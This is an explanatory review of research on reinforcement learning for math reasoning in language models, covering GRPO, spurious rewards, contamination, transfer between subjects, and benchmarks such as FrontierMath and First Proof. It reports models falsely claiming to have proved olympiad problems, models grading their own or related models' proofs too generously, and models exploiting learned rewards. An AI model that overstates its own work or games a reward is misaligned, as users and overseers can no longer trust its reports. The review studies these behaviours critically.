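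This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because an automatic check decides whether the model earns a reward. Math uses final-answer grading, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. DeepSeek used math problems ranging from regional contests to international olympiads, but left out proofs because it is hard to determine whether they are correct. Of the roughly 80,000 reasoning problems, 26,000 were math and the rest covered programming, science and logic, so R1's AIME score doesn't show what practice on math alone would have achieved.

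DeepSeek trained the model with an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model writes a group of solutions to the same problem, and each solution gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model writes eight solutions and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct solution gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. If only one of the eight is correct, its advantage rises to about +2.65. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

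A problem is therefore useful when the model solves it only some of the time. If the model succeeds a quarter of the time, about 90% of groups of eight will contain both right and wrong solutions. If it succeeds 1% of the time, only about 8% will. Contests suited this method well because they supply large numbers of problems at many difficulty levels.

### When a coin toss works almost as well

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) cast doubt on a natural reading of R1's results, that rewards for correct answers had taught the model to reason. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model that many such studies used, with rewards assigned by coin toss instead of by checking answers. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised the score by 29.1 points, rewarding matches to a common wrong answer raised it by 24.1, and rewarding any response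 with a boxed answer raised it by 13.8.

Rewarding answers by coin toss rarely helped other models. Llama models and OLMo, an open model with public training data, mostly stayed level or got worse with such uninformative rewards. The effect on Qwen was also much smaller on the 2025 AIME, whose problems did not exist when Alibaba trained the model. Correct rewards clearly did better on that test, and the others changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

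Shao and colleagues looked for a habit that training might have strengthened and found that Qwen often wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, although it had no way to run the code. Its solutions with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without, and training with uninformative rewards raised the share with code from 65% to about 90% or more. This habit can explain only part of the gain. If every solution had included code and such solutions had stayed 60.9% correct, the score would have risen by 11.5 points, about half the gain from coin-toss rewards.

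Random rewards push a model in a consistent direction, which is also odd, because a coin toss gives every solution an expected advantage of zero and the pushes should cancel out. The later conference version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes this to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far an update can move a token's probability. Once the probability has moved too far, clipping blocks pushes in the same direction but still allows pushes in the opposite direction.

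Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, give an example in which clipping limits changes in a token's probability to 20%. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, so clipping can push the probability up or down. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which is impossible, so clipping can only push the probability up. Over many updates, text that the model was already likely to write becomes even more likely.

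### Problems the model had seen before

Wu and colleagues argue that the text Qwen was likely to produce was often a memorized answer. They gave models only the beginning of a problem and had them continue it. One MATH-500 problem is to find how many whole numbers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is," a Qwen model completed the question word for word and gave the right answer, 7, while a Llama model wrote a different question.

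Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Qwen completed six of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME this way, but none on the 2025 AIME or in a set of problems from May 2025. This is strong evidence that MATH-500 problems were in Qwen's training data, because a model cannot deduce the rest of a question from its opening.

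To test whether contamination also explained the gains from random rewards, the team generated new arithmetic problems such as

45² − (94/6) / ((76/4)/(19/5) − 35³) + 81²,

which comes to about 8,586.0004. The answers had so many decimals that the model almost never matched one exactly, so the team gave partial credit for close answers. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's results. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance.

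Wu and colleagues concluded that contamination was the main cause. But besides being new, their test consists of long calculations with awkward numbers, while competition problems like those in MATH-500 usually require the solver to find an approach. A habit that helps with competition problems might not help with these calculations, even in a model that had memorized no test problems.

Later papers offer different explanations for why random rewards can improve a model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that they switch Qwen from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes clipped training with random rewards as mainly changing how varied a model's outputs are. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, adds a third explanation based on the model's strength, because some models outside the Qwen family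 also improved. A strong model gives fewer wrong answers, so random rewards reinforce fewer of them. The review considers the question open because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping rules.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) give the most direct evidence against contamination as a complete explanation in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They took versions of OLMo-2 saved at different points in its training and tested them on newly generated arithmetic problems. Random rewards did little for versions from the first phase, when the model learned mostly from web pages, but sometimes worked very well on versions from the next phase, which used a smaller selection of high-quality and task-focused text.

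Mao and colleagues then trained an earlier and a later version on the same solutions with the same random rewards. In one comparison, the later version gained 4.5 points on average over 16 runs and the earlier one gained 0.6. In the other, the later version gained 13.7 points and the earlier one 2.9. Since the training was identical, the difference must come from what the versions had learned before.

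The team even replaced the math questions with random tokens. When the prompt still included an instruction to solve a math problem, one of 32 runs raised the score on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random, no run scored above 23%. These results are the best of many runs, and picking out the best one requires an answer key. The averages are better evidence, and they support the narrower conclusion that random rewards can bring out an ability a model already has, even on problems it has never seen.

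### Low starting scores and small exams

Some of the reported gains may not have been real improvements. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most had underreported the model's score before training. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when tested properly. Better prompts, longer answer limits and more careful answer extraction could have produced the same gains without training.

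How much training appears to improve Qwen2.5-Math-7B depends on the starting score. On MATH-500, Shao and colleagues measured 49.4% before training, 70.8% after training with random rewards, and 78.5% after training with correct rewards. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured a starting score of 64.3%, which would reduce the gains from 21.4 and 29.1 points to 6.5 and 14.2. The comparison is rough because the teams tested the model differently, but it suggests that about two-thirds of the gain from random rewards came from learning to answer in the expected form. It also suggests that correct rewards helped about twice as much as random ones, rather than about a third more.

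Small exams are a second source of false gains. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that one model's score on the 2024 AIME varied by up to 8 points among five computer clusters, even with the same software settings. Several methods' gains disappeared on retesting, including the 10 to 15 points reported for Open-RS on several math tests. DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning, held up better. It scored 37.0% on the 2024 AIME and 30.3% on the 2025 one, compared with 28.7% and 22.3% for the model it started from.

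One method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 2024 AIME from 20.7% to 28.0%, and another raised it to 30.7%. On the 2025 AIME, the same methods moved its score from 8.7% to 8.8% and 7.8%, respectively. Hochlehnert and colleagues call this overfitting. Contamination could also contribute, since Qwen could complete some truncated problems from the 2024 exam but none from the 2025 exam. A developer who reported only the 2024 scores would have claimed a gain of up to 10 points that did not carry over to the next year's problems.

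### New ability, or better use of an old one?

Several other teams had proposed that reinforcement learning at the scale of open research draws out what the base model could already do, and Shao and colleagues took their results as support for this hypothesis. DeepSeek's explanation is partly consistent with it. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the base model had been trained on a great deal of math and code, so it could already produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could identify and strengthen the good ones.

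Researchers test the hypothesis with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a trained model solves more problems than its base model in one try but not in many tries, training has probably made existing solutions more reliable without adding new ones. For example, if training raises a model's chance of solving a problem in one try from 10% to 60%, pass@1 rises by 50 percentage points. But the base model already had an 81% chance of solving the problem at least once in 16 tries, so pass@16 can rise by at most 19 points. Training can also lower pass@k if it makes a model's solutions too similar, as OpenAI found with its 2021 generator.

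Hochlehnert and colleagues measured how training changed pass@k on the 2024 AIME. DeepScaleR gained 9.0 points with one try, 0.6 with five and 0.2 with ten, which fits the view that reinforcement learning had made old solutions more reliable. A model called s1.1, which was trained to imitate solutions written by R1, gained 5.7 points with one try, 10.9 with five and 13.5 with ten, perhaps because a stronger model's solutions can include approaches that the student would never have found. But the exam has only 30 problems, and DeepScaleR's gains shrank less on the 2025 exam. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no consistent loss of variety after reinforcement learning.

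Results on new arithmetic problems favor the other side. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with correct rewards did better than the best of its 16 attempts before this training. They think it learned to combine single steps it could already do reliably into longer calculations. Llama3.1-8B did not beat its own best of 16 after the same training. Sixteen attempts is also a weak test of what a model could already do, since a thousand might have found some of Qwen's later solutions.

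Mao and colleagues' work suggests that whether training with rewards creates a new ability is partly a matter of definition. Two versions of OLMo-2 both scored 3.5% on arithmetic before this training. With correct rewards, the best run of one reached 8.5% and the best run of the other 55%. Earlier training had prepared the second version much better, though its starting score did not show it. Whether its ability counts as new depends on whether "new" includes an ability that earlier training had prepared but the model could hardly use.

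GRPO can reward a correct solution only after the model writes one. But each round of training changes what the model is likely to write next, so a long run may reach solutions that the base model would almost never have produced. Experiments with small models and short runs are weak evidence about whether this happens. For people using R1-Zero, the rise in its AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9% is a large practical gain whether or not training produced new solutions. The question matters more for predicting whether the same training would help in a subject the base model knows little about.

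### What a model gains from math alone

That question requires experiments on transfer between subjects. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, began by auditing more than 20 open reasoning models. Most models' math gains had not carried over to other tasks, though transfer was better in models trained with reinforcement learning than in those trained by imitation. The models also differed in size, data and starting point, so the audit could not isolate the cause.

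The team therefore trained Qwen3-14B-Base in two ways on the same math problems, some of them from MATH. In the imitation run, the model learned to reproduce correct solutions written by a larger Qwen model. In the reinforcement learning run, it wrote its own solutions and received rewards for correct answers under GRPO. The table gives the model's accuracy on 10 of the 12 tests.

| Test | Subject | Before | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
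|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Math | 60.4% | 87.8% | 85.0% |
| AIME 2025 | Math | 9.3% | 38.0% | 37.0% |
| GPQA | Science | 42.6% | 57.7% | 55.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7% | 40.6% | 21.9% |
| ACPBench | Planning | 10.7% | 65.4% | 68.6% |
| HeadQA | Medicine | 37.6% | 40.2% | 34.8% |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 69.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 67.7% | 74.0% | 38.2% |
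| CoQA | Conversation about a text | 10.0% | 28.2% | 1.7% |
| HaluEval | Spotting made-up claims | 35.7% | 40.7% | 2.3% |

Reinforcement learning on math raised every score. Imitation nearly matched it on these two math tests and on science, and slightly beat it on planning, but lowered the other six scores. Imitation therefore also transferred to some tasks outside math. The clearest difference is that it damaged performance on everyday language tasks.

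Huan and colleagues suggest that imitation changes a model more than reinforcement learning with GRPO because the model has to produce text unlike its own, while GRPO works with solutions it already writes. One of their measures tracks how far the model's internal activations moved. On math, the average shift was 19.2 after imitation and 8.5 after reinforcement learning, which supports their explanation. On the everyday tasks, the shifts were almost the same, at 38.2 and 36.9, but imitation lowered the average score by about 25 points and reinforcement learning raised it by about 8. The size of the shift therefore can't explain why only the imitation-trained model got worse on those tasks.

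Some of the drop in scores may reflect the format of the model's answers rather than lost knowledge. HaluEval uses yes-or-no questions, so guessing should score about 50%. A score of 2.3% suggests that the model usually failed to give a "yes" or "no" that the grader could recognize. Formatting could also exaggerate gains, because the untrained model scored only about 10% on CoQA and ACPBench and could improve a lot just by answering in the right form.

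The paper's main measure of transfer is sensitive to such low starting scores:

Transferability Index = 100 × (average relative gain on other tests) / (average relative gain on math tests).

The index is based on relative gains, so a rise from 10% to 20% counts as 100%, while a rise from 50% to 60% counts as 20%. The index for reinforcement learning was 79.6 on the other reasoning tests, but ACPBench alone accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the relative gain behind that number. The 15-point gain in science and the 11-point gain in programming are better evidence of transfer, because the model started from reasonable scores on both.

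*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) was less hopeful about reinforcement learning. It compared 18 models with the versions they started from. On average, accuracy rose 2.87 points on tasks similar to the training data and fell 3.19 points on other tasks. Results varied widely between models. DeepScaleR, trained only on math, gained 5.1 points in math and 1.7 elsewhere, while one programming model gained 30.1 points on programming tasks and lost 23.3 on others.

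Hu and colleagues also trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on 40,000 problems in math, programming, or subjects such as law and medicine. Training on math improved performance in programming, and vice versa, but neither reliably improved performance in the third group. Hu and colleagues suggest that gains carry over when two tasks require similar reasoning. A math solution follows fixed logical steps, whereas answering a legal question may require interpreting a long document and weighing conflicting evidence.

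The two teams started from different models, which may explain much of their disagreement. Huan and colleagues trained a base model that did not yet follow instructions well, so almost any training in answering questions could help it. Hu and colleagues chose models that already followed instructions, and the one they trained themselves had also learned from R1's solutions. Math training seems to help less with tasks outside math once a model can answer in the right form.

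### Almost any training raises the math score

Transfer in the opposite direction is easy. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on 5,000 problems from one of four fields and tested it on all four. The logic problems involved "knights," who always tell the truth, and "knaves," who always lie. The puzzles came in 36 other types. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

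| Training data | Math (MATH-500) | Science (GPQA) | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on knights and knaves puzzles raised the MATH-500 score almost as much as training on math did. But training on math raised the logic score only from 21% to 30%, while training on the puzzles raised it to 98%. Hu and colleagues similarly found that training on law, medicine and other less structured subjects helped with math and programming, but not the other way around.

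Yang and colleagues think the base model was trained on a lot of math and much less text about logic puzzles. On this view, any reinforcement learning brings out math skills the model already has, but the model has to learn the puzzles from scratch. This fits the OLMo-2 results, where random rewards worked only after the model was trained on more task-focused text.

Wu and colleagues report that Qwen3 models show signs of memorization similar to those of Qwen2.5, so some of the MATH-500 gain may come from remembered problems. The model may also have learned how to present an answer. The science scores make this plausible. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing should score 25%, but the model started at about 10% and reached only 19.6% after math training. Its gain of 9 points is very weak evidence that math taught it any science.

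Whichever explanation is right, a higher MATH-500 score is weak evidence of what a Qwen model has learned. The four kinds of training raised the score by 18 to 26 points, but training with rewards assigned by coin toss had raised another Qwen model's score by 21. A 20-point gain in math after training on negotiation games would therefore not show that the games had taught a model general reasoning, because the same gain could appear if they had taught it nothing.

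The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends a training run with random rewards as a routine control. Any gain beyond the control's would then be better evidence of learning. The large gain in logic is already more informative than the one in math, because no other training data produced a logic gain nearly as large. But the logic test came from the same dataset as the training problems, so the gain may be limited to problems of that kind.

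Whether math training helps a model in science also depends on the order of training. In a separate evaluation, a model trained on science alone scored 38.3% on GPQA. When Yang and colleagues then trained it on math, its score fell to 25.4%, about what guessing would give. Training on math first and science second produced a score of 40.8%.

### Larger models

All of these transfer experiments used fairly small models, mostly from the Qwen family. Yang and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, and Huan and colleagues trained one with 14 billion. Hu and colleagues' main model was also a Qwen model, but they repeated their experiment on a small Llama model and report consistent results. The largest model in their comparison had 32 billion parameters, whereas DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion. A larger model may have more knowledge for training to bring out.

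The records of R1's development are the closest available evidence at that scale. DeepSeek saved versions of the model before and after the main stage of reinforcement learning on math, programming, science and logic. Between the two versions, the score on the 2024 AIME rose from 59.0% to 74.0%, and the GPQA score from 66.1% to 70.7%. The score for following instructions hardly changed, from 71.7% to 72.0%, and the score on Arena-Hard, which compares the quality of responses to general requests, fell from 77.0% to 73.2%. Guo and colleagues conclude that this training had little effect on tests of what users prefer.

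Factual recall was an exception. The score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, rose from 17.8% to 28.2%, although the training was not meant to teach facts. R1-Zero had scored 30.3% without the imitation stage that began R1's training. The later training may have undone damage from that stage, like the damage Huan and colleagues saw in their smaller model.

R1's largest gains on general requests came in later stages, after DeepSeek added writing and other everyday tasks to the training. No program can reliably grade an essay, so DeepSeek used learned reward models for these tasks. It kept that training short because a model can find ways to exploit a learned reward. A company can train for much longer on math problems with an answer key, so a model may improve faster at math than at writing or advice even if it could learn both equally well.

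o1 showed an uneven pattern as well. ARC Prize noted in 2024 that its scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles were modest compared with its AIME results. It suggested that o1 made fewer mistakes when its training data contained many examples of the steps a task required. That would explain the gap, but ARC Prize could not inspect the training data. A developer could test the idea by training two copies of a large model, one with competition math and one without, and comparing them on other subjects. No company appears to have published such a comparison for a frontier model.

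## 2025 to 2026: models reach the top of research-level math tests

By early 2025, reasoning models trained on competition problems were nearing the maximum score on the AIME. Researchers responded by testing models on newer contests, then on problems that require a written proof, and finally on problems from research mathematics. Models usually did poorly on the harder tests at first, but most of those early results were out of date within two years.

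### Contests newer than the models

A model cannot have memorized a contest problem written after its training ended, so *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested models on new contests within hours or days of each event. It tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven contests.

The team also used the new contests to look for contamination in the 2024 AIME. One year's exam may be harder than the next, so the team adjusted for difficulty using students' results. If students at a certain rank solved 10 of 15 problems in 2024 and 11 in 2025, a model that solved 11 in 2025 should have solved about 10 in 2024. A score of 13 would suggest it had seen some of the problems. Many models scored 10 to 20 percentage points higher on the 2024 AIME than this method predicts, and Alibaba's QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points higher. The gaps were much smaller on the less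 famous Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT).

A 10-point gap for a single model is weak evidence, because it is about one standard error of the difference between two 30-problem exams. The method also assumes that if a problem is easier for students, it is easier for models by the same amount. Neither weakness can easily explain a 40-point gap. An older Qwen model could also complete some truncated problems from the 2024 exam but none from the 2025 one.

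New contests can also be contaminated. Balunovic and colleagues found problems similar to 8 of the 30 from the 2025 AIME already online, though most of these were easy. GPT-5 scored 95.0% on that exam and 88.3% on the HMMT, compared with 84.4% and 66.8% for the top 1% of human participants. But OpenAI released GPT-5 months after both contests, so the model could have been trained on their problems. The team expected contests of this kind to saturate as early as 2026.

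### From answers to proofs

All of those scores came from final-answer grading. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave eleven reasoning models the six proof problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Two experts graded each solution out of 7 points, so each model could score at most 42.

The answer to Problem 5 is much easier to find than to prove. The problem asks for every positive integer k such that the average of C(n, 0)ᵏ, C(n, 1)ᵏ, …, C(n, n)ᵏ is a whole number for every positive integer n. When n is 2, the three numbers are 1, 2ᵏ and 1, and their sum is divisible by 3 only if k is even. This rules out odd values of k, and a few more trials suggest, correctly, that every even value works. No model averaged more than 0.3 points out of 7 for its proof. QwQ worked out that all even numbers satisfy the condition, then put only 2 in its answer box. Petrov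 and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards a boxed final answer.

The best model, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, scored 12.6 points, or 30%. OpenAI's o4-mini, with a reported 99.5% on the 2025 AIME, scored 8.0 points, or 19%. Models claimed to have solved the problem in all but two attempts, in which o3 admitted that it could not give a rigorous proof. A student who fails an olympiad problem usually knows it, so the false claims might be a bigger practical problem than the low scores.

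The team then gave three models the grading scheme and a correct solution to each problem and asked them to do the grading. The table shows the average share of available points each grader gave.

| Model that wrote the proofs | Human experts | o4-mini | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 30% | 29% | 44% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25% | 33% | 47% | 46% |
| o4-mini | 19% | 38% | 51% | 55% |
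| o1-pro | 3% | 30% | 46% | 50% |
| o3-mini | 2% | 26% | 46% | 41% |

o3-mini gave its own nearly worthless proofs almost half marks. o4-mini came closest to the experts but favored proofs by OpenAI's models. In early 2025, then, a proof could look convincing to a strong model and still be wrong, and testing proofs required paying mathematicians.

Four months after the US olympiad, two unreleased systems reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). OpenAI's model and an advanced version of Google's Gemini each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 of 42 points. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) cites Google DeepMind's announcement and a paper arguing that the public Gemini 2.5 Pro could also win gold. Balunovic and colleagues tested that public model on the same problems, and it scored 13.3 points. GPT-5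 did best in their test, with 16 points, three short of a bronze medal. Each model wrote 32 proofs per problem and submitted the one it rated highest. One judge estimated that the scores would have been below 10% without this selection.

That July, the mathematician Terence Tao explained on the social network Mastodon why announced successes are weak measurements. He imagined changing the rules of the IMO for a team of students. The students might get days instead of hours, work together, use textbooks, or receive the questions in a more convenient form. Their team leader might submit only their best solution, or quietly withdraw if none was good enough. Under some of these rules, a team that would normally miss bronze could reliably win gold. Tao concluded that results are hard to compare unless someone other than the competing teams sets the conditions. A gold-medal score shows that a system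 can solve such problems, but it is weak evidence of how often the system does so unless the number of attempts and the cost are also known.

### FrontierMath and its faulty problems

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024. It tried to set test conditions independently and leave much more room for improvement. Mathematicians wrote hundreds of original problems, nearly all of which Epoch AI kept private. Most would take a specialist hours, and the hardest would take several days. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmark FrontierMath exposes the relativity of measuring artificial intelligence*, the best models solved less than 2% of the problems at launch, although they scored above 90% on older math tests. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, and software compares the result with the key. The test therefore still grades only the final answer, although Epoch AI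 had reviewers look for problems that a model could solve by a shortcut.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the benchmark's problems. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 for which it would receive only the problem statements. Many of the mathematicians who contributed had not known that an AI company was paying. Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the arrangement and received it shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model.

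OpenAI's early scores were also hard to interpret because the company had announced two very different scores each for o3 and o3-mini, one of 10% or less and one of at least 25%. Epoch AI pointed this out in a comment on the LessWrong post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. When Epoch AI ran o3-mini itself, the model scored 11%. The higher scores may have come from more computation, extra tools or majority voting, but Epoch AI did not know which.

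Errors in the problems mattered more than access. In October 2025, Epoch AI reported in *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* that models had, between them, solved 57% of the problems at least once. It knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems, allowed for 10% to be safe, and estimated that another 20% were probably beyond the models of the time. An earlier second review of a random sample had found errors in about 1 in 20 problems.

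Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, or 147 of the original 350. Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in the three lower tiers, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4, the hardest. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI's FrontierMath Audit Found Errors in 42% of Problems* reports that AI helped with the audit. Models' scores rose after the corrections and their ranking stayed broadly the same, according to Epoch AI posts collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

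The audit therefore had little effect on comparisons between models, but it cast doubt on the estimate of what they could not do. As of October 2025, no model had solved 43% of the problems, and 42% turned out to have errors. The two groups probably don't overlap completely, because some errors may have been minor and models may have solved some faulty problems anyway. Still, many of the problems that seemed too hard may have been impossible to get credit for.

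In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4, which matches 40 of its 41 private problems. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8%, or 36 of 41. OpenAI's access to some of the problems cannot be the main explanation for scores this high, because Anthropic had no such access. Less than two years after launch, the hardest part of the benchmark had almost no room left to measure improvement.

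### Why private problems did not prevent saturation

Akhtar and colleagues, who found saturation in nearly half of 60 benchmarks, also tested whether common precautions delay it. Private tests were about as saturated as public ones, but the study included only four private tests, too few to show much. Requiring open-ended answers instead of multiple choice made no clear difference. Older and smaller tests tended to be more saturated, and tests written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age. FrontierMath's expert authors may have helped it last, but 41 problems are too few to measure small differences between the best models.

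Their measure of saturation is

index = exp(−R²), with R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE,

where s₁ and s₅ are the highest and fifth-highest scores and SE is the standard error of the difference. An index near 1 means that the top five are too close to separate. To keep very large tests from dominating, the researchers calculate SE as if a test had only √n problems instead of n.

OpenAI's table for Tier 4 lists five scores, from 73.2% for Claude Opus 5 to 97.6% for Astra. If the effective number of problems is √41, or about 6.4, R is about 1.3 and the index is about 0.18, which counts as low saturation. By this measure, Tier 4 still separated the five models when Astra came out. But it could no longer measure progress beyond Astra, a limit the index is not designed to detect.

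The choice of √n also affects the headline result that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated. When Akhtar and colleagues used n instead, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category (of five), although the order of the benchmarks hardly changed. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the share counted as saturated.

### Experts grade the proofs

First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, takes problems from mathematicians' own work and has experts read the proofs instead of using an answer key. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) describes the second round, in June 2026. The graders met for two days at Harvard and accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and easy to repair, roughly a journal's standard for requesting small revisions. The best system solved six or seven of ten problems, depending on how strictly one judges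 the borderline cases. In one proof, the AI carried out a strategy that the mathematicians who posed the problem had thought of but found too tedious to pursue.

For the third round, in October 2026, thirty reviewers graded five systems on ten new problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages. Each system had 24 hours and no human help, and a wrong answer scored lower than no answer. According to First Proof (2026), the best system was ProofCouncil, a harness that calls a model many times and checks its work. It solved nine problems using GPT-6 Astra, which solved seven on its own. A system built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model, solved none.

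ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems and Astra solved seven, but ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888, about fifty times as much as Astra's $36. With so few problems, the difference in scores could be chance, as could the two-problem improvement each system made since June.

Reviewers judged the citations adequate in four of Astra's ten solutions and in seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions received negative average marks for their writing. These faults make a proof harder to check and can hide whose ideas it uses, though they don't make it wrong. Grading against an answer key would not have detected them.

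### Open problems on a fixed budget

Expert grading is slow, and problems with known solutions cannot show whether a model can go beyond what people have done. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test that uses only unsolved problems. They come from the mathematician Thomas Bloom's catalog of 1,217 problems posed by Paul Erdős, which range from minor curiosities to questions at the center of a field. Bloom chose 68 that were still open in August 2026 and that he considered important and difficult.

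A model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The model gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. At launch, GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two versions of Claude Fable solved none.

This is far below Astra's 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, but the tasks differ in more than difficulty. FrontierMath problems have answers already known to the people who wrote them. An Erdős problem might need an idea that nobody has had, and the model must also translate its proof into Lean, so it could fail this benchmark even after finding a correct proof. The translation can be the larger job. When an OpenAI model settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture, the written proof took 18 pages and a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because the proof relied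 on a deep result that nobody had yet put into Lean.

Epoch AI also made many less systematic attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets, and reported them separately from the score.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

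Astra solved two of these problems on every attempt, while 172 attempts at other problems all failed. A larger budget helped with a few problems but made no difference on most.

The costs quantify Tao's objection. A company that announced only the five solutions could truthfully say that each cost less than $1,400, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved. Companies announced most of the impressive AI results of 2026 without such figures, and Epoch AI designed the benchmark partly to provide them.

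### AI systems prove major open results

A single result is a poor measure of a model's overall ability, but it can be strong evidence that a model can contribute to mathematical research. When OpenAI announced Astra, it said the model had helped improve a result about prime numbers. Mathematicians had recently shown that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 240 apart, and the new proof lowers this bound to 186.

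OpenAI reported a second result, in which Astra improved a bound on the size of unusually large gaps between primes by changing a term that had stood for more than 80 years. The company published proofs of both results and a shortened version of the model's chain of thought. The five Erdős problems that Astra solved in Epoch AI's tests had also been open, and Lean checked every step of those solutions.

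These results contradict the belief that language models can only reproduce or rearrange solutions from their training data. GSM1k had already weakened that belief by showing that models could solve new grade-school problems, but those closely resembled old ones. Nobody knew a solution to any of the five Erdős problems in August 2026, so Astra could not have memorized one, and the Lean check rules out a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning. Astra may have combined known techniques in a new way, but human mathematicians do that too, and skeptics can no longer use this objection to predict any failure. The bound of 186 is weaker evidence of what Astra can do alone, because OpenAI credits the model only with helping to establish it.

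Ordinary mathematicians have also begun using these systems. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4% in April. In 6%, the authors credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Some of the rise may be because mathematicians have become more willing to admit using AI.

### Is the best math model also the best at other work?

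Epoch AI has collected evidence on how well math scores predict performance in other fields. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, giving models more credit for doing well on harder tests. The scale has arbitrary units, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and no maximum. Separate indices use only math or only software engineering tests.

In September 2026, Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a record score of 170 in math. In software, it scored 164, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Someone choosing between the two for programming by their math scores would have picked the slightly weaker one. The three-point difference is less than a sixth of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Earlier Claude models had also done better in software than in math relative to their general scores, although that difference seemed to be narrowing by May 2026.

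Models that score well on one test tend to score well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how 17 benchmarks rank models. A rank correlation of 1 means two tests put the models in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 between tests of the same kind and 0.68 between tests of different kinds. This suggests that a math test predicts performance in another field almost as well as a test from that field does.

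But much of this correlation could reflect the passage of time. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task. If five new models all beat five old ones on two tests, the rank correlation between the tests would average 0.76 even if, within each group, a model's rank on one test were unrelated to its rank on the other. A median of 0.68 could therefore occur even if math scores were almost useless for choosing among current models.

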